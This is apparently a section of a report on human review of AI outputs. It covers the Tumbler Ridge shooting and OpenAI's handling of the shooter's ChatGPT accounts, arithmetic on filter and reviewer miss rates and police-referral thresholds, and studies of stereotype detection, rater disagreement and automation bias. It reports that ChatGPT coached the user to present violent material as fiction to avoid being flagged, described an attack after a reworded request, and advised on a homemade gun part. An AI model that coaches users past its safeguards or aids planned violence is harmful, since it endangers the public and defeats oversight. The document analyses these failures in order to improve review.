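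The staff who wanted to call the police met most of the conditions for effective review. They saw the conversations, looked for signs of violence, recognised what they believed was a real danger and had time to discuss it. But like Jones at Microsoft, they couldn't make the most important decision, which in their case was whether to call the police. OpenAI could close the account without outside help, which ended that breach of its rules but did not make Van Rootselaar any less dangerous.

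The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the police named her as the attacker, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone can make matters worse, because the company can no longer monitor the person unless it recognises them when they return.

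### The user's messages and ChatGPT's replies

Until September 2026, the public knew something about why OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar but almost nothing about what ChatGPT had written back. That month, Mark Follman of the magazine *Mother Jones* described conversations from both accounts. He told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of it (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. His article does not describe its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*).

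According to Follman, Van Rootselaar wrote about weapons, described long fantasies of mass killing and becoming notorious, and uploaded graphic pictures of violence and self-harm. Her last exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, were about earlier shootings.

In its conversations with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, ChatGPT sometimes refused or objected. But when she told it, from her second account, what had happened to her first, it explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and advised her to present violent material as fiction or as hypothetical so that she would "never get flagged again". *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) also quotes it advising her, "You can still be twisted." After she reworded a request it had refused, it described an attack in detail.

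A second report by Follman, published in November, covers an exchange from September 2025. According to Owen (2026), in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, ChatGPT praised a homemade gun part in a photograph the shooter had uploaded and later gave technical advice about it. The exchange took place about three months after the ban, so the staff who debated her case in June could not have seen it.

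Early in December, OpenAI lost an attempt to keep the conversations secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). An amended lawsuit filed on 8 December alleges that Van Rootselaar had played out a school shooting with ChatGPT dozens of times (CBS News, *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*). The plaintiffs want to prove negligence and chose which exchanges to quote, so the full conversations may include more refusals than the complaint suggests. None of this establishes that she would not have attacked the school without ChatGPT, but the replies were dangerous and a safeguard should have stopped them.

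Follman has asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, but the company hasn't told him. If they didn't, the filter missed months of violent conversations, possibly because it treated them as fiction. If they did, somebody failed to act on the flag, and a better filter would not have helped.

Fiction is difficult for human reviewers as well. The AILuminate safety standard, for example, allows a character in a story to encourage a crime, and a crime novelist's requests can look much like those of someone rehearsing a murder. A reviewer is much more likely to tell them apart after reading the account's full history, including any earlier ban, than after reading a single scene.

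A reviewer should also judge the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's public statements about June 2025 concern the user's conduct and the decision to remove her. But if ChatGPT coaches one user on avoiding its safeguards, it may do the same for others, and banning the first user won't prevent that. The reviewer needs a way to send such replies to the people who train the model.

### What OpenAI and governments did after the shooting

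On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the killings (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa later that month and called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. On 26 February, O'Leary announced changes to how the company refers users to the police and wrote that it would report Van Rootselaar's first account if it discovered the account now. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to prioritise the most dangerous ones.

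That is close to an admission that the old threshold was too high. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

Governments have mostly responded with demands and lawsuits. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). By November, the province was suing OpenAI for negligence, as were survivors and witnesses, and Sharma was still calling for stronger regulation. The new referral rule is OpenAI's own policy, so the company can raise the threshold again unless a law requires the rule.

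### How a filter and reviewers combine

In June 2025, OpenAI's process was to review flagged content. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much such a process can miss.

Suppose that users have a million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

1. The filter catches 90% of the dangerous conversations, which is 900. It misses 100.
2. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 others, which is 9,990. The reviewers therefore receive 10,890 conversations.
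3. At 30 seconds each, reading them takes about 91 hours.
4. The reviewers recognise 80% of the 900 dangerous conversations in their queue, which is 720. They pass over 180.

The filter catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and the reviewers recognize 80% of those, so together they find only 72%. Even reviewers who never made a mistake would find at most 900 of every 1,000, because they would never see the 100 that the filter misses.

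Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, harmless conversations are so numerous that they make up about 92% of the queue, or 11 for every dangerous one. Halving the filter's false-alarm rate would cut the review time to about 49 hours without removing any dangerous conversations from the queue.

Thirty seconds is also very little time to judge a conversation. Van Rootselaar's messages extended over several days, and a dozen people who discussed them disagreed. Giving every flagged conversation five minutes would take about 908 hours. A company could instead keep the quick first reading and spend 20 minutes on each conversation that still looks dangerous. If reviewers wrongly pick out 5% of the harmless ones, or about 500, the second reading would cover 1,220 conversations and take roughly 407 hours. Both readings together would take about 498 hours, a little over half the time needed to give every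 conversation five minutes. The second reading would not catch the 180 dangerous conversations missed in the first.

For a service with 100 million conversations a day, even 30-second reviews would require about 1,130 people working eight-hour shifts. They would spend those shifts reviewing violent material, with the same risk of distress as the raters who label it for training. This is a strong reason for companies to improve their filters before hiring more reviewers.

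### Where to set the threshold for telling the police

After reviewers find a dangerous conversation, they still have to decide whether to report it. Many people write violent things without intending to act on them, so there would be far fewer actual attackers than the 1,000 dangerous conversations in the example.

Suppose only 10 of the million conversations come from someone who will attack. At the same rates, the filter and the reviewers find about seven of them, along with 500 false alarms. If the company reports everyone the reviewers flag, about 1.4% of its reports concern a real attacker.

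Whether that is acceptable depends on how the benefit of a correct report compares with the cost of a false one. If p is the probability that the user will attack, B the benefit of reporting a real attacker and C the cost of reporting a harmless person, a report is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If B is 200 times C, the company should report anyone whose probability is above about 0.5%, and the reports in the example easily qualify. But a report prevents nothing unless the police can act on it. If they could stop only one in four of the reported attacks, B would fall to 50 times C, the threshold would rise to about 2%, and the same reports would no longer be justified. People who agree about the value of a life can still disagree about the threshold because they disagree about how many reported attacks the police could stop.

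The Tumbler Ridge attack is a good argument for lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police, at least the requirement that a threat be "imminent". A chatbot company can read what someone types but seldom knows whether they have bought a weapon or chosen a day. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after the first flag, so a rule that requires imminence would have missed a plan formed that summer. The police may also know whether the person has guns at home or has threatened a classmate, which the company doesn't. With that information, a local officer might recognize a threat in a message that looks like fantasy to OpenAI.

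Companies can also report threats on a large scale. Meta says it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. Because Meta also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the figure doesn't show how many reports a chatbot alone would produce. It also doesn't show how many of the threats were real.

Privacy is one reason to keep the threshold high. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and with a lower threshold, employees would read more of these conversations and pass more to the state. The same rule would apply in countries where the police treat criticism of the government as a threat of violence.

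False reports can also do serious damage. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of a frightened teenager who was repeating a joke. Some groups may be wrongly reported more often than others, such as people who write in African American English, because language models are biased against some dialects. Hundreds of weak reports could also make it harder to notice the seven that matter.

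Finally, a reporting rule may lead people who are afraid of their own violent thoughts to stop mentioning them to chatbots. Some of them would have accepted a crisis line's number from a chatbot, and others may move to a model on their own computer, where nobody can review their conversations. It is uncertain how many people the rule would deter. Users already know that companies read some conversations, and those most determined to cause harm have the strongest reason to hide their intent.

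On balance, the case for dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent is stronger than the case for reporting every violent conversation. A company could report a credible plan regardless of when the violence is meant to happen, but require evidence such as a particular target, practical preparation or a fixation that persists over weeks. Trained staff should review the whole account before deciding, and the employees who first read the conversation should be able to appeal to someone outside the chain of command if their leaders decline to report it. In less certain cases, the company could restrict the account, offer crisis support and check again a week later. Unlike a ban, this would let the company keep monitoring the person.

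Companies could also publish how many users they refer to the police each year and how many of those referrals involved a real danger. Outsiders could then estimate p from actual cases and judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

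## Experiments on whether people notice stereotypes

The OpenAI employees who read Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages disagreed about what to do, but the violence in the messages was obvious. A stereotype is easier to overlook, especially when it appears only as a pattern across many pictures and nobody is counting. Researchers have tested how often people miss these patterns and whether people who do see harm agree about it.

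### Happy white faces and unhappy Black faces

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Chen, Jang and Sundar, reports three online experiments with 769 people. The researchers built 12 versions of a prototype AI system that recognises emotions in faces, and showed participants pictures presented as its training data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were white and the unhappy ones Black. A system trained on such pictures may learn to treat skin colour as a sign of happiness and then misread a smiling Black person. In the second experiment, the pictures left out a group, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions.

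The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of pictures. In one set, the white faces were happy and the Black faces were unhappy, and another set reversed this. A third set showed only white people, a fourth showed only Black people, and in the fifth, race and emotion were unrelated.

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments. Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Participants were much more likely to call the system biased after seeing it misread Black faces but read white faces correctly.

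Black participants noticed bias more than white participants did, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They may have paid more attention because the unflattering pattern depicted Black people, or recognised the stereotype sooner because they had met it before. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but both are more likely than a general skill at spotting uneven sets, which should have led Black participants to notice the all-white pictures too.

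Training pictures are only partly comparable to generated ones. To call the system biased, participants had to see the pattern and then work out that it would make the system unfair. Some may have seen it without knowing what training data does. Reviewers of generated pictures don't need that second step, because the pictures themselves do the harm. But the task was also easier than real reviewing in one way, since participants saw the faces together and sorted by emotion, while an editor may see one picture a week. The experiments show that most people can look at a completely skewed set and raise no objection, but because of these differences they don't give a miss rate for reviewers of generated pictures.

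### One portrait made from many pictures

People did detect bias when researchers summarised a generator's output for them. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, turned large batches of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL into one portrait for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". The method has three steps:

1. The generator makes many pictures from the same short prompt.
2. Software locates 468 points on each face and discards faces that are turned or tilted too far. It then rotates, resizes and shifts the rest so that the eyes always fall in the same place.
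3. For each pixel, the software takes the median colour value across all the pictures.

Taking the median keeps the portrait sharp because unusual pictures barely affect the result. If a pixel has brightness values of 40, 45, 50, 60 and 220 in five pictures, the median is 50, while the mean is 83.

Ding and colleagues then surveyed 291 Americans. About half saw the 40 portraits with captions, and the rest saw a table of the gender split and average skin tone for each prompt. Both groups reported that the generator drew white-collar workers with lighter skin and criminals with darker skin. On a five-point scale, average agreement that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64. The portraits worked about as well as the table but took less time, an average of 56 seconds compared with 83.

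Republicans were more concerned after seeing the portraits than after seeing the table. Ding and colleagues find this encouraging because Republicans who saw the table were the least concerned group. But this was one of only two significant results in 114 such tests, and at the 1% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

Seeing the output together is not enough for people to notice stereotypes, since participants in the emotion experiments also saw sets of pictures and still missed the bias. Other differences may matter more. The survey's captions tied each face to a role, so viewers could compare the doctor with the felon. The survey also asked directly about gender and skin tone before it returned to whether AI treats groups equally, so participants knew what to look for. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have relied on what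 they already believed about AI.

No group in the survey saw the pictures one at a time, so the survey can't show how much the portraits helped. A better test would show people the same 20 pictures one at a time, in a grid or as a portrait, and ask only some of them about race and gender. Meanwhile, an editor who keeps a count of recent pictures can also put them all on one screen and check who appears in which role.

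Portraits can also hide part of what the images show. The median follows the larger group, so 60 pale faces and 40 dark ones produce a portrait not much darker than 100 pale faces would. The method also removes most of what surrounds the face, so a portrait of an aid worker would leave out the Black children around her, and with them the "white saviour" stereotype. Ding and colleagues warn that a portrait published without an explanation could reinforce the belief it was meant to expose.

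### Pictures that match what people expect

A reviewer may also miss a stereotype because they share it. For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the United States. Participants read prompts such as "a photo of a French person", described or sketched what they imagined, and then saw pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stability AI without being told that a machine had made them.

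Many of the stereotyped pictures matched what participants had imagined. One participant expected a picture of a French person to include narrow streets, a small café and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Another imagined a scientist in a white coat and "huge glasses", and called the scientist "he" throughout. Participants rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity among their expectations, unless the picture made it very obvious. Someone who assumes that a scientist is a man has no reason to remark on a picture that shows a man.

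In the second part of the interview, participants chose between pictures from the original prompts and pictures from prompts that a language model had rewritten to avoid stereotypes. The rewriting had cut the researchers' stereotype score by 51% to 69%, depending on the type of prompt. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the new pictures 72 times and the originals 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. If they had noticed the stereotypes and disliked them, they should have chosen the new pictures much more often.

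That doesn't prove that participants prefer stereotypes. The rewritten prompts often replaced one person with a group and made the scene more generic, and participants may have disliked those changes. For "a felon", the new pictures also matched the prompt less closely. Barve and colleagues also argue that some familiar details are harmless, such as traditional dress on a sushi chef.

Some participants resisted the stereotypes. One regretted that the pictures of "a beautiful person" included no men. Another first said that light-skinned women matched their idea of beauty, but preferred the more varied set once they saw it. The comparison seems to have made this participant aware of their assumption.

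Barve and colleagues report that people with personal ties to a group were often more sensitive to stereotypes about it, but their evidence is mixed. One participant who imagined a scientist with huge glasses was thinking of a roommate who studied physics and looked like that, which suggests that knowing someone from a group can also confirm a stereotype. The study had 17 participants, only two of them white, so it is better evidence of how people reason than of how common each reaction is.

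*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults. People made fewer biased choices when the options included fewer stereotyped pictures, but awareness of stereotypes alone did not stop them from choosing ones they considered harmless. A picture editor would probably gain more from a varied set of options than from bias training.

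The emotion researchers have since tested giving people advice while they use the tool. In a study of 344 people, described in Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026), an image generator commented on some users' prompts before generating an image. For "beautiful girls in the forest", it warned about defining women by their looks and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest". These users reported more awareness of bias than people who got no coaching, but they also found the tool more frustrating. It had also objected to "a cute toad". The study measured self-reported awareness, so it doesn't show that users would notice a stereotype in the finished image.

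### How raters' beliefs and backgrounds change the verdict

Even reviewers looking for harm disagree about where it is. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained ordinary swearing. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

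One set of questions measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Part of this correlation is close to true by definition, since people who think racism has ended are unlikely to see it in a post about wanting a white history month.

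The raters' race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ reliably on the posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the dialect posts racist (a correlation of 0.09).

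Such differences can carry over into filters, which learn from raters' labels. In a second study with 571 posts, Sap and colleagues compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic text. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference between the two correlations narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best.

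Most rating projects use three to five people per item, too few to reveal much about who disagrees with whom. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate every conversation, then dropped 19 for careless work, which left 104 raters per conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and anyone who answered "yes" to at least one was counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

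That is a low bar, but the crowd's majority still passed many conversations that an in-house safety expert had marked as unsafe. Only the expert found harm in 30% of the conversations, and only the majority did in 4%, so the two verdicts differed on 34%. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may recognise harms that others miss, or they may enforce rules that others find too strict. Aroyo and colleagues also caution that some of the disagreement within the crowd may come from mistakes or badly designed questions instead of sincere differences.

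In *Whose View of Safety?*, some of the same researchers extended the method to pictures. They recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 generated pictures. On average, the groups' ratings were fairly similar. The probability that a Black rater found a picture more harmful than a white rater did was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

Averages can hide a consistent disagreement about a few pictures, so the researchers simulated an ordinary review. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, repeated this 100 times, and kept the pictures that one side usually flagged and the other usually passed. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged.

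Trained raters who applied a written safety policy also missed many of the pictures that the varied panel had judged biased, and so did two automatic filters. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the policy or their own experience led them to miss these pictures. The researchers had also favoured pictures that earlier raters disagreed about, so people would disagree less about a normal day's output.

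### How a majority vote loses a warning

Suppose a company asks 25 people, five of them Nigerian, to check pictures for a website with readers in many countries. All five Nigerian reviewers object to a picture of a cat's eye because of its association with witchcraft, and nobody else does. An ordinary street scene also gets five objections, but they are scattered across the group.

| Picture | Objections from 5 Nigerians | Objections from 20 others | Total | Majority verdict |
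|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's eye | 5 | 0 | 20% | Pass |
| Street scene | 1 | 4 | 20% | Pass |

A company that keeps only the verdicts, or only the totals, can't tell the two pictures apart. But the pattern of objections for the cat's eye is very unlikely to be due to chance. If five of the 25 people had objected at random, the probability that they would be the five Nigerians is 1 in 53,130.

Adding raters makes a majority vote more likely to override a minority's objection. Suppose a fifth of available raters belong to a group that always objects to a certain picture, and nobody else ever does. A random panel of five will reject the picture only if it includes at least three people from the group, which has a probability of about 6%. A random panel of 25 needs 13 people from the group, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

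A company that measures reviewers' quality by how often they agree with the majority would also mark the Nigerian reviewers down for their correct judgment of the cat's eye, and might eventually stop hiring them.

### Changing the panel and the voting rule

A varied panel achieves little if the company decides by simple majority. The company could instead reject a picture whenever most of the reviewers in any one group object. That would preserve the warning about the cat's eye but cause more false alarms. If each of 30 groups independently objects to 2% of harmless pictures, about 45% of harmless pictures will draw an objection from at least one group (1 − 0.98³⁰). It therefore seems better to let a group's objection trigger a second look than to give every group a veto.

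Race, age and gender also don't capture every relevant difference between reviewers. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that a panel balanced by race could still lean heavily one way in its beliefs about racism. Screening reviewers for their beliefs might correct this, but an employer would struggle to justify rejecting applicants over their answers to political questions, and the panel's verdicts would lose credibility with anyone who disagreed.

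A cheaper option is to have a language model answer as a member of each missing group. *Whose View of Safety?* tested this with a small version of Google's Gemma. Telling the model which group to represent raised the correlation between its ratings and that group's real ratings from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. Larger models may do better, but a company would still need people from the group to check the answers.

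Sap and colleagues recommend recording the spread of opinions instead of reducing it to one label, and giving moderators an explanation of what a post implies about a group. For example, an editor who learns that every Nigerian reviewer objected to a picture, and why, could drop it from the Nigerian edition and keep it elsewhere. The editor could do little with a rating of "20% harmful" alone. However, somebody still has to choose a cut-off for a filter that must block or allow a picture in a fraction of a second.

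### Reviewers from the group depicted

The emotion experiments and the picture ratings both give reasons to include reviewers from the group that a picture shows. People from that group notice some things that others miss, but not everything. They also disagree with each other, as Egyptians did about the skin colour of BuzzFeed's Barbie, so one reviewer can't speak for all of them.

The main objection is that this gives the worst work to the people it hurts most. A Black reviewer who checks pictures for racism has to look at racist pictures all day, and may then have to persuade colleagues who saw nothing wrong. In a mostly white newsroom, they may have to do this on top of their normal job. If a racist picture gets past review, colleagues may blame the reviewer because they expected that person to catch it.

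Good working conditions can reduce the burden. *Whose View of Safety?* showed raters the prompt first, then let them choose whether to view or skip the picture. It also encouraged breaks, pointed raters to psychological support, and paid $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. A company could reduce the burden further by teaching all its reviewers the best-known stereotypes, such as the portrayal of criminals as dark-skinned, so that it needs to consult people from the stereotyped group only about less familiar ones.

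None of this settles whose judgement should decide. Somebody has to choose which groups sit on the panel, and that choice favours some complaints over others. The picture study used two genders and five ethnic categories, partly because enough people could be recruited in each. It did not reserve places for Indigenous people, disabled people or members of different religions, although religion was one of its topics. Groups can also disagree. A religious reviewer might object to a picture of a Muslim drinking alcohol, while a Muslim who drinks might object to its removal.

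Sap and colleagues would like platforms to share such decisions with the people affected, for example through "digital juries". A jury would make the choice less arbitrary, though the platform would probably still select the jurors and write their instructions. A newspaper or charity could reasonably let reviewers from the depicted group stop a picture until an editor has answered their objection in writing. The editor would then make the final decision and take responsibility for it, and the objection would stay on record if readers later complained.

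## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a biased AI

Reviewers often see an automated rating before they make their own judgment. A flagged conversation may arrive with a score, and a picture in an editor's queue has often already passed a filter. Automation bias can then lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, for example by approving a racist picture because software rated it safe, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Some people instead reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

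The strength of automation bias varies widely. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public gave up their own answer for wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so 3.9% of the time. Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

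### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on people to catch a system's mistakes. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do. Its study, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers recruited 528 Italians and Germans as "applicants". Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received money from a lender, had it tripled and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

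Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more addition problems or returned more money.

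The outcome measure was how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed their chance of being chosen, after adjusting for age, education, income and interview score. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The advice still changed the direction of the gender bias, so a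 reviewer can ignore a system most of the time and still pass on some of its bias.

Participants also had their own prejudices. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. Their choices reflected these preferences about as much with either AI as with none. Human review therefore added the participants' bias without removing the AI's.

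Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and participants were paid for picking the best performer, not for treating applicants equally. An AI that leaves out gender and nationality can still be unfair, because other characteristics, such as income, can differ between men and women. But the participants were working professionals who knew which characteristics the AI used, so they had a better chance of resisting it than many reviewers do.

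### Choosing job applicants on biased advice

In a University of Washington experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 Americans screen applicants for eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner, and eight badly paid ones, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and a separate test had shown that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the fifth applicant therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

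Each participant did one round without AI and three with simulated advice. Neutral advice recommended one applicant from each group. Moderately biased advice favored white applicants as often as three real language models did in the researchers' tests, or favored the other group that often. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

| AI advice | Mostly white choices, high-status jobs | Mostly white choices, low-status jobs |
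|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours other applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours other applicants | 9% | 14% |

The differences between no advice and neutral advice were not statistically significant. With moderate bias, participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. For high-status jobs, for instance, the AI that favoured white applicants recommended them about 74% of the time, and participants chose mostly white applicants 75% of the time. Participants resisted severe bias only slightly.

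The design probably explains much of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's result. Because the four main applicants were equally good, participants could settle a difficult choice by following the AI, without picking a worse applicant. They also didn't know that the study was about bias. The European professionals could see differences between applicants, had money at stake and had been given a warning.

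Wilson and colleagues also found that, among participants who called the advice unimportant, severe bias that matched familiar stereotypes changed the results by only 4% on average. This bias favoured white applicants for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones. Severe bias in the opposite direction changed the results by 49.3%. People may be less likely to resist a prejudice they don't expect than one they recognise. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

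About half of the participants took a five-minute implicit-association test before screening applicants, and the rest took it afterwards. The test compares how quickly someone sorts words or pictures when, for example, white faces and high-status words share a key and when they don't. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first seemed to increase the selection of applicants who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores didn't help predict their choices either. These results give employers little reason to rely on the test to protect applicants from a biased system.

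The participants were members of an online panel, not professional recruiters, and all the main applicants had men's names. The round without AI always came first. These limitations are unlikely to explain a change from 9% to 90%.

### Checking an AI's labels

A third experiment, led by researchers at LMU Munich, had right and wrong answers, so it could measure how many errors people missed. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. If it was wrong, half of them only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to find and type in the right figure.

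Participants who had to supply the right figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% in the other group. That difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

Accuracy can rise even when people miss more errors, as an example with invented rates shows. Seven of the ten tables counted towards the score, and four of those seven had wrong suggestions. If the miss rate rises from 35% to 37% while the false-alarm rate falls from 33% to 25%, accuracy rises from about 66% to 68%. A manager who watched only accuracy would think review had improved, even though it would have got worse for harmful content, where a miss usually matters more than a false alarm.

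Effort is the likely reason. Accepting a suggestion took one click, while rejecting it meant searching the table again, so unsure participants had a reason to accept. Survey researchers see the same behaviour in respondents, who learn which answers lead to follow-up questions and start to avoid them. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects.

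Participants who had expressed a dislike of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey, and they performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts. It made no difference whether there was a bonus for the most accurate 10%, or whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

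Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the task's rules. The instructions were at the bottom of every screen, so access to the rules was not enough. Because the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, it can't show how many of these errors people would have made anyway.

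### From CVs and emissions tables to pictures and text

All three experiments concern decisions and labels, not offensive pictures or text. The CVs and emissions tables contained nothing offensive, whereas a racist caricature can shock a reviewer whatever score a filter gives it. The results therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would approve openly vile material on an AI's recommendation.

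These experiments are more relevant to stereotypes that are visible only across many outputs. A recruiter who picks two white applicants and one Black applicant from four good candidates has done nothing visibly wrong, and neither has an editor who accepts one picture of a male scientist.

The effect of effort should also apply to generated content, because it depends on how much work it takes to reject something, not on the subject. An editor who can approve a generated picture with one click, but must write a new prompt and wait for another picture after rejecting it, is much like the participants who had to type in a figure. The errors that depended on rules resemble harms that take special knowledge to notice, such as the collar on BuzzFeed's Vietnamese Barbie. Nobody has yet confirmed these parallels with generated content.

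### How many harmful items people and AI miss

Very few studies directly measure how many harmful generated items human reviewers miss. The closest is a small check in *ReVision* (2026), which tested software that removes unacceptable content from generated pictures. Annotators recognised the weapon, nudity, drug, public figure or copyrighted character in the unedited pictures in 602 of 630 judgements, a miss rate of 4.4%. However, the content was overt, and the annotators had a list of what to look for, which didn't include stereotypes.

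Tests of automatic filters usually treat human labels as the truth, so they can't show what the humans missed. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which uses human labels this way, found that 98.2% of the generated pictures OpenAI's filter flagged as sexual were sexual, but this figure doesn't measure how many sexual pictures the filter missed. Neither OpenAI's filter nor ShieldGemma, Google's equivalent, had a specific category for stereotypes or hate speech.

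The evidence is better for videos that people post online. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers looked for drugs and alcohol, for death, injury and war, and for children's content, which some advertisers have to avoid.

| Reviewer | Material | Target items missed | Flags that were wrong |
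|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators in *ReVision* | Generated pictures | 4% | Not given |
| Professionals in Levi and colleagues | Posted videos | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Posted videos | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | Posted videos | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, death, injury and war only | Posted videos | 36% | 6% |

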